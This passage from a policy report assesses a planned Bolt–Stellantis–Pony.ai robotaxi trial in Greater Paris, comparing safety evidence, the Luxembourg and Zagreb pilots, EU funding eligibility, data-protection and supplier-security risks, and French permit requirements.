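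A limit on actual harm would cover both kinds of error. The EU's approval rules for these systems give an indicative level of one death per 10 million hours of operation, roughly the French average for a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. A commitment of that kind would be more informative for residents of the five municipalities than Vincke's.

### What 33 vehicles could measure

France's official road-safety observatory, ONISR, recorded about 3,200 deaths in mainland France in 2024 and estimated that around 230,000 people were injured, some 16,000 of them seriously. The police record roughly 50,000 injury crashes a year, and traffic amounts to about 600 billion vehicle-kilometres. Bolt's 33 vehicles would cover 2.9 million km a year at an average of 20 km/h. The table gives the number of cases to expect over that distance at average French rates, and how long the vehicles would have to drive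 without a case to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was lower.

| Outcome | Expected cases a year | Years needed without a case |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.015 | 195 |
| Serious injuries | 0.08 | 39 |
| Injury crashes recorded by police | 0.24 | 12 |
| All injuries, including estimated unreported ones | 1.1 | 2.7 |

These figures are approximate. The national average includes motorways, where injuries are rarer per kilometre than on city streets, and the table does not account for crashes that involve two vehicles, which are common. The true rate for human drivers in the north-western suburbs could be several times higher, which would shorten all the periods. At three times the average, the vehicles would still need 65 years without a death.

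Two years without a death would show very little about the vehicles' safety, because ordinary drivers covering the same distance would have about a 97% chance of the same result. Two years without any injury would be more encouraging but still inconclusive, given the average injury rate.

Minor collisions happen often enough to compare the vans with human drivers. Flannagan, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2023), in *Establishing a Crash Rate Benchmark Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Human Ridehail Data*, studied ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco and counted every contact, including those nobody reported to the police. Their results imply a collision roughly every 25,000 to 30,000 km. If drivers in Greater Paris are similar, a human-driven fleet the size of Bolt's would have around 100 collisions a year, and an evaluator could tell within a year whether the vans had half as many.

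The evaluator could also count red lights missed, emergency vehicles obstructed and pedestrians passed too closely. None of these is a reliable substitute for counting deaths, since a system might have fewer minor collisions and still fail to recognise someone lying in the road. Safety operators also complicate the count, because they prevent some of the crashes the evaluator wants to measure. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the van would have done, but the result depends partly on the simulator.

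### Waymo's crash data

The strongest evidence that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses 91 million km driven with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Bolt's 33 vehicles would take more than 30 years to drive that far.

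They compared Waymo's crashes with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same areas. They counted crashes regardless of fault, adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives most and allowed for unreported human crashes. Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death by 85%. The last figure is based on few events, so its margin of error is wide. In a later update on its website, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

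The researchers worked for Waymo, and their adjustment for unreported human crashes is debatable. But the differences are too large for that adjustment to explain, and Waymo publishes the underlying crash data. Vehicles with a low injury rate can still have a serious fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, even though nothing had broken in that case either.

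These results show what a mature system can achieve, but they are not evidence of how safe Pony.ai's would be in Greater Paris. The two companies use different software and sensors, and Waymo had years of driving in its cities. A driving system also has a longer view at a wide American junction with traffic lights than on a narrow street with delivery vans on both sides, scooters passing between lanes and drivers giving way to traffic from the right. France has about five road deaths per billion kilometres, against nearly eight in the United States, so a vehicle that is much safer than the average American driver has a smaller lead over the average French one.

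Waymo may provide more relevant evidence before the Paris trial starts. Kapela reported that the company would begin mapping and tests in Munich and planned a commercial service there by the end of 2027. If it keeps to that date, its results will show how well its American record carries over to a European city.

### Pony.ai's safety record

Pony.ai's fleet grew from just over 500 robotaxis in August 2025 to 2,768 at the end of September 2026. The company reports the latest figure in its third-quarter results, Pony AI Inc. (2026), *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. Toyota and the Chinese carmakers BAIC and GAC build the three seventh-generation models. All three now run commercially without anyone at the wheel, and the service area in Guangzhou alone exceeds 1,000 square kilometres. This is substantial experience, but none of the three models is a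 Stellantis van.

In October 2025, Pony.ai reported that its vehicles had travelled more than 55 million km, but only part of this was driverless because the total includes tests with safety operators on board. In the prospectus for its 2024 New York listing, the company reported about 3.9 million driverless kilometres out of 33.5 million. The driverless total must have grown a great deal since, because most of today's vehicles joined the fleet after August 2025.

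Few Pony.ai incidents are publicly known. They include the Fremont crash and a robotaxi that caught fire at the roadside in Beijing in May 2025, with no passengers aboard and no injuries. This short list is weak evidence of safety because China has no public crash register like the one NHTSA keeps for American robotaxis. Outsiders cannot make the comparison for Pony.ai that Kusano and colleagues made for Waymo.

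Insurance premiums are an indirect measure of safety. According to Pony AI Inc., the premium for each seventh-generation robotaxi fell by 19% at renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver, from about half in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate crashes, so the lower premium is some evidence of safety. It may also reflect a discount for a large fleet, the terms of the cover or the choice of easier roads, and Pony.ai has an interest in publicising it.

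The company's record in Europe is too short to estimate a crash rate. It had driven just over 200,000 km in Zagreb by the end of October 2026, and average French drivers would have about a 98% chance of covering that distance without a police-recorded injury crash. The partners could make the Chinese record more useful by obtaining Pony.ai's event data and the distance driven without an operator, and giving both to the Paris evaluator. They would also have to show which parts of the software, sensors and computers remain the same in the Stellantis van.

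### Simulation and the safety case

Simulation can fill some of the gaps that road testing leaves. Engineers can simulate the pedestrian stepping out from behind the lorry a million times, at different distances, in rain or at night, to find the combinations in which the van stops too late. They can also test every new version of the software in the same scenarios before it is used on the road.

But a million simulated hours cannot replace a million real ones in the rule of three. The rule applies only if the test hours resemble the hours in service, and engineers choose what goes into a simulator. If the simulated pedestrians in Clichy behave like pedestrians in Guangzhou, the software may pass every test and still misjudge real people in Clichy. Pony.ai also trains its software in simulation, so an evaluator should test it on scenes not used in training. Comparing the simulated results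 with closed-track tests and local recordings would show how far to trust the simulation.

Developers combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the pedestrian, Pony.ai would have to show that the sensors detect people at the required distance and that the planner slows down beside parked lorries. Stellantis would have to show that a fully loaded van can stop in the distance the planner assumes, even after one brake channel has failed. Vincke's figure of 10⁻⁸ would support only this last claim.

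A safety case can be wrong if it omits a hazard, as happened when Uber's developers overlooked pedestrians away from crossings. It is therefore much more valuable if engineers from outside the companies can read it and look for missing hazards. The partners could then use the trial to check its assumptions on real streets. For example, if the safety case assumes that the van detects a person emerging from behind a lorry within 0.3 seconds, 33 vans will encounter enough such people in a year to test this.

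## The same driving system in Luxembourg and Zagreb

Pony.ai has two projects in the European Union that resemble the plan for Greater Paris. In Luxembourg it works with Bolt and Stellantis, but the cars do not yet carry passengers. In Zagreb it works with other companies, and people have been paying for rides since April 2026. Luxembourg is therefore the better place to see how well the Paris partners work together, while Zagreb is the better place to see how the driving system performs in a city with passengers.

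### The Luxembourg launch

Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis presented the Luxembourg programme on 8 June 2026 in Bissen, a small commune north of the capital. In their joint release, published by WebWire, they said they would test Pony.ai's seventh-generation vehicles and aim for "driverless readiness" by the end of the pilot. Paperjam's *Bolt is taking on Uber in Luxembourg*, a report from the event, adds that the first cars were to run around Bissen before the summer and later as far as the airport. Bolt planned to use up to 30 cars. Charlotte Eisner called 30 "the magic number" for testing a service, because Bolt also has to learn how to maintain the cars and keep them charged and available. She offered Greater Paris up to 33, so about 30 looks like Bolt's usual size for a trial.

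The cars did not start running before the summer. After the launch, Marc Naether, Bolt's head of public policy for the Benelux countries, said in Luxembourg Trade & Invest's *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis test self-driving in Luxembourg* that the company was still waiting for its permit. According to Tageblatt's *Fahrerlose Autos in Niederanven und Bissen* (2026), the permit took effect on 1 November, and Bolt announced on 26 November that the cars were running. Five and a half months after the launch, Bolt had a sixth of the planned fleet on the road.

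Nearly five of those months passed before the permit took effect, and less than four weeks passed afterwards. The ministry may not be to blame for the wait, which also depended on when Bolt filed a complete application. But the ministry already knew the driving system. Chronicle.lu's *Pony.ai Granted Authorisation to Test Autonomous Vehicles in Luxembourg* (2025) reports that Pony.ai received a one-year permit in March 2025 for three vehicles in the commune of Lenningen, where it worked with the local coach company Voyages Emile Weber. Bolt therefore waited for approval of a second project with the same supplier, in a country whose government wants such tests.

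Kayser (2026) reports in *Bolt a Pony.ai testen aktuell zu Lëtzebuerg fënnef autonom Autoen* that the new test should last a year and spread gradually to Luxembourg City. Kayser lists narrow roads, the mix of vehicles sharing them and roundabouts as the main European difficulties. A vehicle circulating on a roundabout at 30 km/h covers 20 metres in 2.4 seconds. If the autonomous car needs three seconds to pull out and gather speed, it can enter ahead of a vehicle 20 metres away only if that vehicle turns off first, and many drivers do not indicate. A system that always waits is safe, but at rush hour it may hold up a queue for a long time. The Paris suburbs also have plenty of roundabouts, so the waiting times in Luxembourg would be useful to the Métropole.

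### Chinese cars and the missing van

At the June launch, Paperjam's reporter saw three white Arcfox Alpha T5s, electric SUVs from the Chinese carmaker BAIC, around one black Stellantis shuttle. ArenaEV's *Stellantis joins forces with Bolt and Pony.ai to launch self-driving taxis* describes the official picture, which showed only the shuttle, with sensors on its roof and the logos of all three companies.

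The five vehicles that started in November are probably all Arcfox cars. AtmoGreen Studio's *Robotaxis au Luxembourg* says they are, and that none is a Stellantis. AtmoGreen Studio is a French website that compiles other sources, so this is weak evidence without confirmation from the companies. But it fits the June release, in which the partners listed Pony.ai's seventh-generation vehicles as the ones to be tested and the van as a separate contribution from Stellantis. The Arcfox is one of those seventh-generation models.

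If AtmoGreen Studio is right, Bolt began its first trial 13 months after Pony.ai and Stellantis agreed to work together, and the trial did not use the vehicle that Greater Paris is most likely to use.

The van may still be making progress elsewhere, for example on a closed track. Starting with the Arcfox also makes engineering sense because Pony.ai already knows how that car brakes and steers. If it behaves oddly in Bissen, the local roads are probably the cause. With a new van, engineers would have to work out whether the road or the vehicle was responsible.

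The Luxembourg results will cover only part of what Paris needs. They can show whether the software can handle European signs, markings and drivers. But a van's sensors sit higher and have different blind spots, and a full load of passengers lengthens its braking distance, so Pony.ai would have to recalibrate the system and repeat some of the tests. The date when a van joins the Luxembourg fleet will therefore be more informative about Paris than the number of Arcfox cars.

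### Why the operator has to stay in Luxembourg

*Luxembourg*, Connected Automated Driving's summary of the country's test rules as of July 2024, states that a safety driver is always required and that permits generally last a year and can be renewed. The mobility and economy ministers, Backes and Delles (2026), told parliament in January that every authorised project had a safety driver on board who could step in at any moment. Kayser attributes the requirement to European rules. But companies are testing without a driver in Zagreb, which is also in the EU, so there cannot be an EU-wide ban on driverless testing.

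Eisner's 2027 date for driverless operation in Luxembourg therefore seems to depend on a change in the rules as well as on the cars' performance. Naether expects parliament to adopt a law on commercial services that year. Under the Luxembourg government's bill, a driverless vehicle would need European or national type approval and registration. The company responsible for remote supervision would then file a declaration with the minister, who would have seven working days to acknowledge a complete file. The service could start after the acknowledgement.

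That last step is quick, but obtaining type approval could take much longer. The company would also have to file again if it changed the system's technical design or operating scope in a way that could affect road safety. Backes and Delles said robotaxis would begin in limited areas, on defined routes or for specific needs, although Naether's interviewer mentions an ambition to roll out automated driving nationwide by 2028.

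The 2024 rules also require very little data. According to Connected Automated Driving, companies do not have to fit a black box or report accidents to the authority, and test reports are not public. Unless Bolt's permit contains stricter conditions, the programme could run for a year without anyone outside the companies learning how often the safety operators took over. The Métropole could avoid this by asking Bolt and Pony.ai for the Luxembourg records before the Paris trial begins. Its negotiating position is strong while the partners still need municipalities to agree to routes.

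### The paid service in Zagreb

In Zagreb, the Croatian company Verne owns the fleet and runs the service, while Pony.ai supplies the driving system, which is installed in Arcfox Alpha T5s. The Next Web (2026) reported on 26 March that the two companies had formed a partnership with Uber. Verne opened the service in early April, and eMove360's *VERNE ROBOTAXI IN ZAGREB* (2026) confirms that the public could book and pay through its app from the first day. The service launched with ten vehicles, according to EVwire. They run daily in a 90-square-kilometre zone that includes the airport (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *Pony.ai, Verne and Uber launch commercial robo-taxi service in Zagreb, Croatia*). That is one car for every nine square kilometres, so passengers in much of the zone would often have a long wait.

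Verne has also designed its own robotaxi, but it was not yet on public roads in March. In both Zagreb and Luxembourg, a European company wants to use a European vehicle, but the Chinese car was ready first. The Greater Paris partners have not announced any plan to use a Chinese car in the meantime. They could probably start sooner with Arcfox cars, but Stellantis would then have little to contribute to a trial meant partly to showcase its platform.

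Verne and Pony.ai accurately call the service commercial, since passengers pay, but it opened with a safety operator in each car. A licensed operator was still behind the wheel when Uber added the rides to its app in August, according to The Next Web's *Uber’s first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*. Because the service still pays operators, it is not evidence that the business can cover its costs.

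In a release of 10 September carried by Stockwatch (2026), the companies then announced fully driverless test rides, without an operator, on a 22-kilometre route between the airport, a business district and Verne's headquarters. They planned to add routes over the following months until they covered the whole zone. Browning's article on Bolt and Lucid dated public driverless rides to August, but the companies' own, narrower description is safer to rely on. In September they still described driverless commercial operation as a goal.

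Driving a single route is much easier than serving a whole zone. Engineers can study every junction and bus stop along a 22-kilometre route and keep the car away from streets it handles badly. A passenger who can choose any two addresses in 90 square kilometres may send the car down hundreds of different streets. For Paris, this suggests starting with a few fixed routes from a station, which would also suit the partners' aim of covering the last kilometre.

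By September, the Zagreb fleet had driven more than 200,000 km and completed "several thousand" customer rides. Even if that means 9,000 rides, the cars drove about 22 km for each one, which is a long trip for a zone of this size. They probably drove much of that distance without customers, testing routes or heading to the next pick-up. With ten cars in service for about five months, 9,000 rides would also be fewer than six per car per day, a number an ordinary ride-hailing driver can complete in a few hours. The low number could reflect weak demand, limited availability or caution by Verne, but the company has not yet shown in Zagreb that such a fleet can carry many people.

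EVwire described one fault during a filmed ride, when the car slowed to 40 km/h where it should have slowed only to 70. The safety operator reported it, and Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, said things like this "take a very long time to fix". The error was minor, although a driver following closely might not expect a car to lose that much speed. It also shows that Pony.ai was still adapting the system to local roads after the service had opened. In AAP's *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), Pony.ai presented the launch as proof that its technology adapts to different environments. The driverless tests are better evidence, because until then a person in the car could correct its mistakes.

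Pejković also confirmed that Verne's remote staff cannot take over the driving. Luxembourg's bill would allow this, since it defines a remote operator to include someone who takes back control of the vehicle. Bolt should be careful about relying on that provision, because the EU rules do not let a remote operator drive. Verne's approach would be easier to transfer to Paris.

### The two cases beside Greater Paris

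The table counts months from each public announcement: 8 June 2026 for Luxembourg, 26 March 2026 for Zagreb and 23 October 2026 for Greater Paris.

| | Luxembourg | Zagreb | Greater Paris plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Probably Arcfox Alpha T5; Stellantis van promised | Arcfox Alpha T5 | Stellantis, model not announced |
| Permit | Scientific tests only | Paid rides allowed under Croatian rules | Still to be obtained |
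| People on board | Safety operator | Safety operator in the public service as of August; none on driverless test rides | Not announced |
| Passengers | None | Paying public | Residents; fares not announced |
| Fleet | 5, with up to 30 planned | 10 at launch | Up to 33 |
| Traffic | Two small communes, later the capital | City centre, business district, airport | Dense suburbs |
| Months to first operation | 5.5 | Less than 1 | 14 to 26 |
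| Months to driverless tests | 7 to 19, if they start in 2027 | 5.5 | No date |
| Months to paid rides | No date | Less than 1 | 38 to 50, if they start in 2030 |

On these figures, the partners have enough time to start a trial with safety operators in Greater Paris in 2028. Even if the preparations took twice as long as in Luxembourg, they would finish in September 2027. But Bolt spent its five and a half months in Luxembourg mainly on permits and local preparations, apparently for a car that Pony.ai already had. In Paris the partners also have to get a new van ready. If they want a year of road tests before a start in January 2028, the tests have to begin by January 2027. For a start in December 2028, the tests could begin as late as December 2027.

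Zagreb's short intervals are misleading because companies choose when to announce their plans. Verne announced its partnership about two weeks before opening, after what it described as several years of development and work with regulators. The Paris partners announced their plan more than a year ahead. A fairer measure is the five months between Verne's first paid rides and the announcement of driverless tests. At that pace, a Paris trial that began in January 2028 would reach driverless tests on one route around June. That estimate is optimistic because Pony.ai was already running the same Arcfox model without drivers in China, while the Stellantis van has no record of driverless operation.

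The places also differ greatly in size and density. Bissen and Niederanven have around 10,000 inhabitants between them, while Clichy, the kind of suburb the Paris partners may choose, has about 60,000 in three square kilometres. A car there will meet far more pedestrians, scooters and badly parked vans per kilometre, so a good record in the two communes would not carry over directly. Zagreb, with about 770,000 people and a large tram network, is closer to the conditions in Greater Paris. But Verne works in one city under Croatian rules, while Bolt and Stellantis will need agreements with several municipalities and approvals from the French authorities.

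Luxembourg City should be a harder test for the same partners, but the programme reaches it only gradually, and the test year ends around November 2027. Results from the city's busiest streets may therefore come just weeks before the earliest possible start in Greater Paris, too late to change much about the vehicles or the choice of routes. If the partners start towards the end of 2028 instead, they will have about a year to use the results.

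## The European programme the partners applied to

The partners submitted the Greater Paris plan to Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities), a European Commission initiative to spread Level 4 services in cities. The Commission has not announced any funding or official status for the plan as a result. A related EU grant is open to bids until February 2027, but its draft rules exclude companies established in China, a potential problem for a project that may depend on Pony.ai.

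### What the initiative asks of cities

Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, announced the ADACities programme in Brussels in June 2026. The Commission wants cities to move from isolated trials to services that can make a profit. Participating cities will aim for fleets of 100 or more autonomous vehicles by 2030, according to the Commission's launch notice, *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative to bring autonomous driving technology* (2026).

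Connected Automated Driving's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published* (2026) lists three kinds of service: robotaxis, shuttles for public transport and "advanced Level 4 point-to-point navigation", in which a car, possibly a private one, drives itself from one address to another. Bolt's vehicles would be robotaxis, or closer to shuttles if passengers with different destinations ride together.

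Bolt has offered up to 33 vehicles, a third of the ADACities minimum of 100, so the expansion planned for 2030 would have to add at least 67. Even a fleet of 100 would be small by international standards. Euronews (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China and the United States had around 8,000 robotaxis in more than two dozen cities in 2025, an average of up to about 330 per city. If all 39 groups that responded to the Commission reached 100 vehicles, Europe would have 3,900 in 2030, about half the number China and the United States had in 2025.

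ERTICO, a public-private partnership for transport technology that took part in the launch forum, reports that cities consistently ask for automated shuttles, feeder services for public transport and urban deliveries. The Paris partners aim to cover the last kilometre from a station, which fits that demand better than a general robotaxi service would.

### An expression of interest, and what it is worth

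The Commission began with a call for expressions of interest, in which groups led by cities describe the service they want, their partners and the obstacles they expect. The Commission uses the replies to plan its next steps. A reply does not entitle a group to a grant or replace a permit from the national authorities.

The original deadline was 30 September, according to the CCAM Partnership's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published*. The Commission extended it to 20 October, and the Paris partners announced their plan three days later. They could therefore accurately call themselves candidates, but nobody had had time to assess their candidacy.

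On 4 December, the European Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities* reported 39 expressions of interest and summarised them without naming or ranking any city. It announced no selection or funding. The launch notice had referred to "selected EU cities", so a selection may follow, but for now Greater Paris has the same status as any other applicant.

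Some applicants already have experience of automated passenger services, while others are still preparing routes and operating arrangements. Greater Paris has features of both groups, since Bolt and Pony.ai are testing in Luxembourg but the partners have not yet agreed routes with any municipality.

The Commission found that differences between national approval procedures complicate deployment, particularly across borders. Applicants also worry about how to sustain a service financially after the test phase. Bolt shares this concern and has made a larger fleet conditional on a clear path to commercial operation. A grant for the trial would only delay this problem.

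The Commission also found that fares, accessibility and reliable connections matter as much as the vehicles' performance. This makes the absence of Île-de-France Mobilités from the partnership a bigger handicap.

Respondents also favoured sharing operational experience between cities, with protection for personal data and commercial interests. Small fleets benefit most. If ten cities with 33 vehicles each recorded near-misses in the same way, an evaluator could study 330 vehicles, although differences between the cities' streets and driving systems would limit the comparison.

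### One grant of €15 million

The available funding comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation programme. The European Commission is accepting bids until 16 February 2027, including from cities that did not answer the earlier call. It plans a networking session for possible applicants on 10 December.

In the draft text of its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 Horizontal Activities* (2026), the European Commission sets aside €15 million and expects to fund a single project with five to seven city pilots. The draft dates from May, and its terms may have changed since. The deadline, for one, is now a month earlier than the planned date of 18 March given in Ufuk Avrupa's *Another new call autonomous vehicles will be opened under Horizon Europe programme* (2026).

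| Draft condition | Position of the Greater Paris plan |
|---|---|
| Electric Level 4 vehicles | The likeliest van has an electric version |
| Five to seven pilots in at least five countries | Needs partner cities in at least four other countries |
| At least one pilot between neighbouring cities across a border | Another pilot would have to provide it |
| Sharing of data, AI models and experience between pilots | Partners promise aggregated data for their own evaluation |
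| A common European evaluation method | Partners have five headings but no published method |
| A complete, qualified system by the end of the project | Stellantis has a production target of 2029 |

The partners therefore cannot win this grant with the Paris plan alone. They would have to join or assemble a consortium, which could include Bolt's other projects. Bolt already plans a pilot in Helsinki, which ERTICO names as one of the frontrunners that appeared at an ADACities session in June. Luxembourg is close to France, Germany and Belgium, so it could host the cross-border pilot. But Bolt's cars there use Pony.ai's system, so Luxembourg would have the same eligibility problem as Paris.

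The draft also favours countries that have signed, or plan to sign, a declaration on cross-border test areas. Eighteen countries signed it in June, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026), and the total had reached 22 by the end of September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026). A city elsewhere can still qualify by showing comparable readiness.

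If the winning consortium divided the grant equally, each pilot would receive between €2.1 million and €3 million, or €65,000 to €91,000 per vehicle for 33 vehicles. If each vehicle ran for 12 hours a day with a safety operator on board, it would need 2.4 full-time operators on a French 35-hour week, before holidays and sick leave. If each operator cost the employer €40,000 a year, that would come to €96,000 per vehicle, so the grant would not cover one year of safety operators. The companies would also have to contribute, because Horizon normally pays at most 70% of a business's costs in a project of this type.

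Under the programme's rules, the Commission has up to five months after the deadline to inform applicants (mid-July 2027) and up to eight to sign the grant (mid-October 2027), which would suit a 2028 start. But the odds of funding are poor, because even if the winning consortium chose all its pilots from the 39 groups, at most seven of them, or 18%, would receive money.

The obligations attached to the grant could be more useful to the Métropole than the money. It could use the common evaluation method to compare its results with other cities'. The sharing requirement would also give it a reason to ask for more than aggregated data. Pony.ai and its competitors may resist sharing their AI models, which are their most valuable asset, though the draft lets participants agree the terms and share through a neutral body.

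### Whether Pony.ai can take part

The Horizon call is for an Innovation Action, a type of grant for bringing nearly finished technology into use. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026, version of 18 May) bars legal entities established in China from all Innovation Actions, including as subcontractors or unpaid partners. The Commission can grant exceptions case by case.

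Pony.ai also has a base in Luxembourg, but applying through a European subsidiary probably would not help. Corvinus University's *Key changes in the Horizon Europe 2026-2027 Work Programme* describes the restriction as also covering companies that Chinese entities control, as does UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* in similar terms. Pony.ai's lawyers might dispute who controls it, because its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands and listed in New York and Hong Kong, but most of its vehicles and operations are in China.

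Bolt could instead try to buy the driving system as equipment, since EU grants treat purchases differently from subcontracting. This might work for sensors that need no further attention, but Pony.ai would have to adapt its software to a new van and to French streets, then update it throughout the trial. Because that is a large part of the project's work, the Commission would have good reason to treat Pony.ai as a subcontractor.

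An exception is conceivable, because the Commission justifies the bar mainly by the risk that European know-how will pass to China, and the most advanced know-how in the Greater Paris project would be Chinese. But Pony.ai would also learn how a Stellantis van responds to its commands and how people drive in French suburbs. Officials would also have to explain why a fund meant to strengthen European suppliers should help a Chinese competitor enter their market.

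The partners could avoid the problem by naming a supplier other than Pony.ai. Stellantis already works with Wayve, a British company, and British companies are eligible because the United Kingdom is associated with Horizon Europe. However, Wayve is part of Stellantis's project with Uber, Bolt's main rival. The partners would also lose much of the benefit of the Luxembourg tests, which involve Pony.ai's software. Since the grant would cover so little of the cost, Bolt may reasonably decide to keep Pony.ai and forgo the grant.

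### Whether the plan is "EU-centric"

ADACities has a less strict requirement for European involvement than the Horizon grant. In the launch notice, the European Commission requires partnerships to be "EU-centric". Carmakers and technology from Europe must form the core, but partners from elsewhere may take part. The Commission does not say what share of the technology must be European or which parts count as the core.

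The Paris plan arguably qualifies. All three partners are European: the Métropole is a French public authority, Bolt is an Estonian company and Stellantis has its legal seat in the Netherlands. Stellantis builds its mid-size van in northern France. Bolt would deal with the passengers, and the Métropole would decide what the service is for. Pony.ai is only a potential provider, and the L4-Ready Platform lets Stellantis replace it.

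Supporters can also argue that European companies need a mature driving system to learn how to run a driverless service. The Commission admits that Europe lags in deployment. Waiting for a European system with a record like Pony.ai's could leave Stellantis without customers for its platform while Chinese carmakers sell complete robotaxis.

The case against is that the driving system is closer to the core than the van, judging by what happens if a partner leaves. Without Pony.ai or an equivalent, the others have vans and an app but no driverless service. Without Stellantis, Bolt and Pony.ai could use Chinese cars, as they apparently do in Luxembourg. The driving system is also the part that improves with experience, so much of what the companies learn in Greater Paris would make Pony.ai's product better.

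The American computers add to the problem because Nvidia's Hyperion does not fit well with the Commission's wider policy of technological sovereignty. The Commission links ADACities to that policy, which is meant to draw on Europe's own semiconductors, cloud services and AI computing centres. But Wayve's project with Stellantis also uses Nvidia technology, and European chipmakers have no direct equivalent, so a strict rule against American computers would exclude many of the strongest applicants.

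The plan is harder to defend as EU-centric while Pony.ai is the intended supplier. The Commission is open to outside partners, so a foreign company could provide an important part, but Pony.ai would provide the driving system itself. The plan would be fairly easy to defend if it used a European driving system on Nvidia computers. The Commission could still accept the Pony.ai version into ADACities, where the wording gives it discretion, and refuse to fund it through Horizon.

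### Video, location data and software updates

Vehicles like these record a lot about people who never chose to use them. If 33 vehicles each ran Pony.ai's usual 14 cameras for 12 hours a day, they would record 5,544 hours of video daily, including footage of pedestrians, number plates and the entrances to homes and clinics. The lidars would add precise measurements of the streets. Separately, Bolt would know who booked each trip and where it started and ended.

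This is more sensitive because the trial is planned for the north-western suburbs, and France's domestic intelligence service has its headquarters in one of them, Levallois-Perret. A single film of its street would show little that a passer-by couldn't see, but months of footage from passing vehicles could show which cars arrive regularly and when. The partners could reduce this risk by keeping vehicles off certain streets or deleting recordings made there.

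In their release, Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis promise "full compliance with applicable data protection requirements" when they use data for the evaluation. The law already requires this, and the promise does not specify how long anyone will keep the footage or whether engineers in China will be able to see it.

Storing the footage in Europe would not by itself prevent people elsewhere from opening it. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely without adequate safeguards. Any assurance from Pony.ai would therefore need to cover remote access as well as the location of its servers. It would be more convincing if a European company held the encryption keys and an outside auditor checked the access records. The drawback for Pony.ai is that its engineers, who use recordings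 of real traffic to improve the software, might have to do that work in Europe.

The other risk is that someone interferes with the vehicles. A supplier that can update a driving system remotely can also disable it, and so could a hacker with the same access. Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a Chinese-built Yutong bus in 2025 and found that the manufacturer could reach its battery and power controls over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus, but did not find that it had ever done so. The Métropole could commission a similar test on a Stellantis van before it carries passengers.

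A fault or attack that stopped thirty-three vans at once would disrupt traffic in a few suburbs for a morning. With thousands of vehicles, the same fault or attack could block ambulances across the region. The authorities could accept Pony.ai for a small trial but refuse to let a large service depend on it. They would need to tell Bolt this before the company invests in expansion.

### Rules on foreign suppliers

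The EU already has a model for judging mobile network suppliers. The criteria in the European Commission's annexes include a company's ownership, government links and security practices, and the laws of its home country, which it cannot change. If the EU applied similar criteria to cars, it could classify Pony.ai as high-risk without finding any misuse of data.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including transport. ERTICO reports that cybersecurity risk assessments for connected vehicles were also on the agenda at the ADACities session in June. The United States has gone further and barred Chinese-controlled driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year. The EU could adopt a similar rule after the partners have spent two years fitting Pony.ai's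 system to the van.

France could set its own conditions sooner. At the October conference, Tabarot said he wanted the country to keep control of the technology, which is hard when only a foreign supplier can modify the software. He could act on this by requiring European data storage, independent checks of each update and a way for the fleet operator to stop the vehicles safely without Pony.ai's help. Those conditions would reduce the risk of misuse, but France would still depend on Pony.ai for improvements.

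China could also restrict the supply of driving software. It proposed export controls on AI technologies in October 2026, and if the final list covers driving software, Pony.ai might need permission to send new versions to Europe. Sharing AI models, as the draft Horizon call requires, would more clearly be an export, because a European body would receive the model itself and not just a vehicle that runs it.

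Dependence on Nvidia is a less immediate risk than dependence on Pony.ai. If the United States restricted exports, the computers already in the vans would keep working, although the partners might be unable to buy more or get security updates. A driving system needs frequent updates as roads and traffic rules change, so losing Pony.ai's support could end the service within months. Bolt and Stellantis could limit the damage by testing a second driving system on the same van, but they would have to pay for much of the safety work twice.

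## The permits and approvals the service needs

The partners need an experimental permit from the French transport minister to run a trial in 2028. A regular paid service needs EU approval for the van and its driving system, and a French safety assessment of the whole operation, including the streets and the control centre. The experimental permit does not entitle the partners to either.

### The experimental permit

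*Ordonnance n° 2016-1057 du 3 août 2016* (Ministère de l'Environnement, 2016), which parliament amended in 2019, sets the rules for trials. The transport minister decides whether to allow a trial after consulting the interior minister and, where relevant, the road manager, the traffic authority and the public transport authority. In a suburb like Clichy, the road manager would be the municipality or the department, the traffic authority would usually be the mayor, and the public transport authority would be Île-de-France Mobilités.

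Île-de-France Mobilités could therefore have a say, although only an advisory one. It may not be sympathetic to the plan. *Île-de-France Mobilités lance le premier projet régional concret de navette autonome* (Kapela, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it presented a strategy of shared shuttles, with no robotaxis in prospect. The partners would do better to hear its objections before they apply.

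According to the list of documents reproduced by WebLex, a French legal information site, applicants for a trial have to identify every section of road, the signs and equipment needed there, and the local traffic and parking rules. They also have to provide a file on computer security, proof of insurance and a completed questionnaire, which takes up 12 pages in a guide to permit applications by Université Gustave Eiffel (2021). The partners cannot complete the application until municipalities have agreed to routes.

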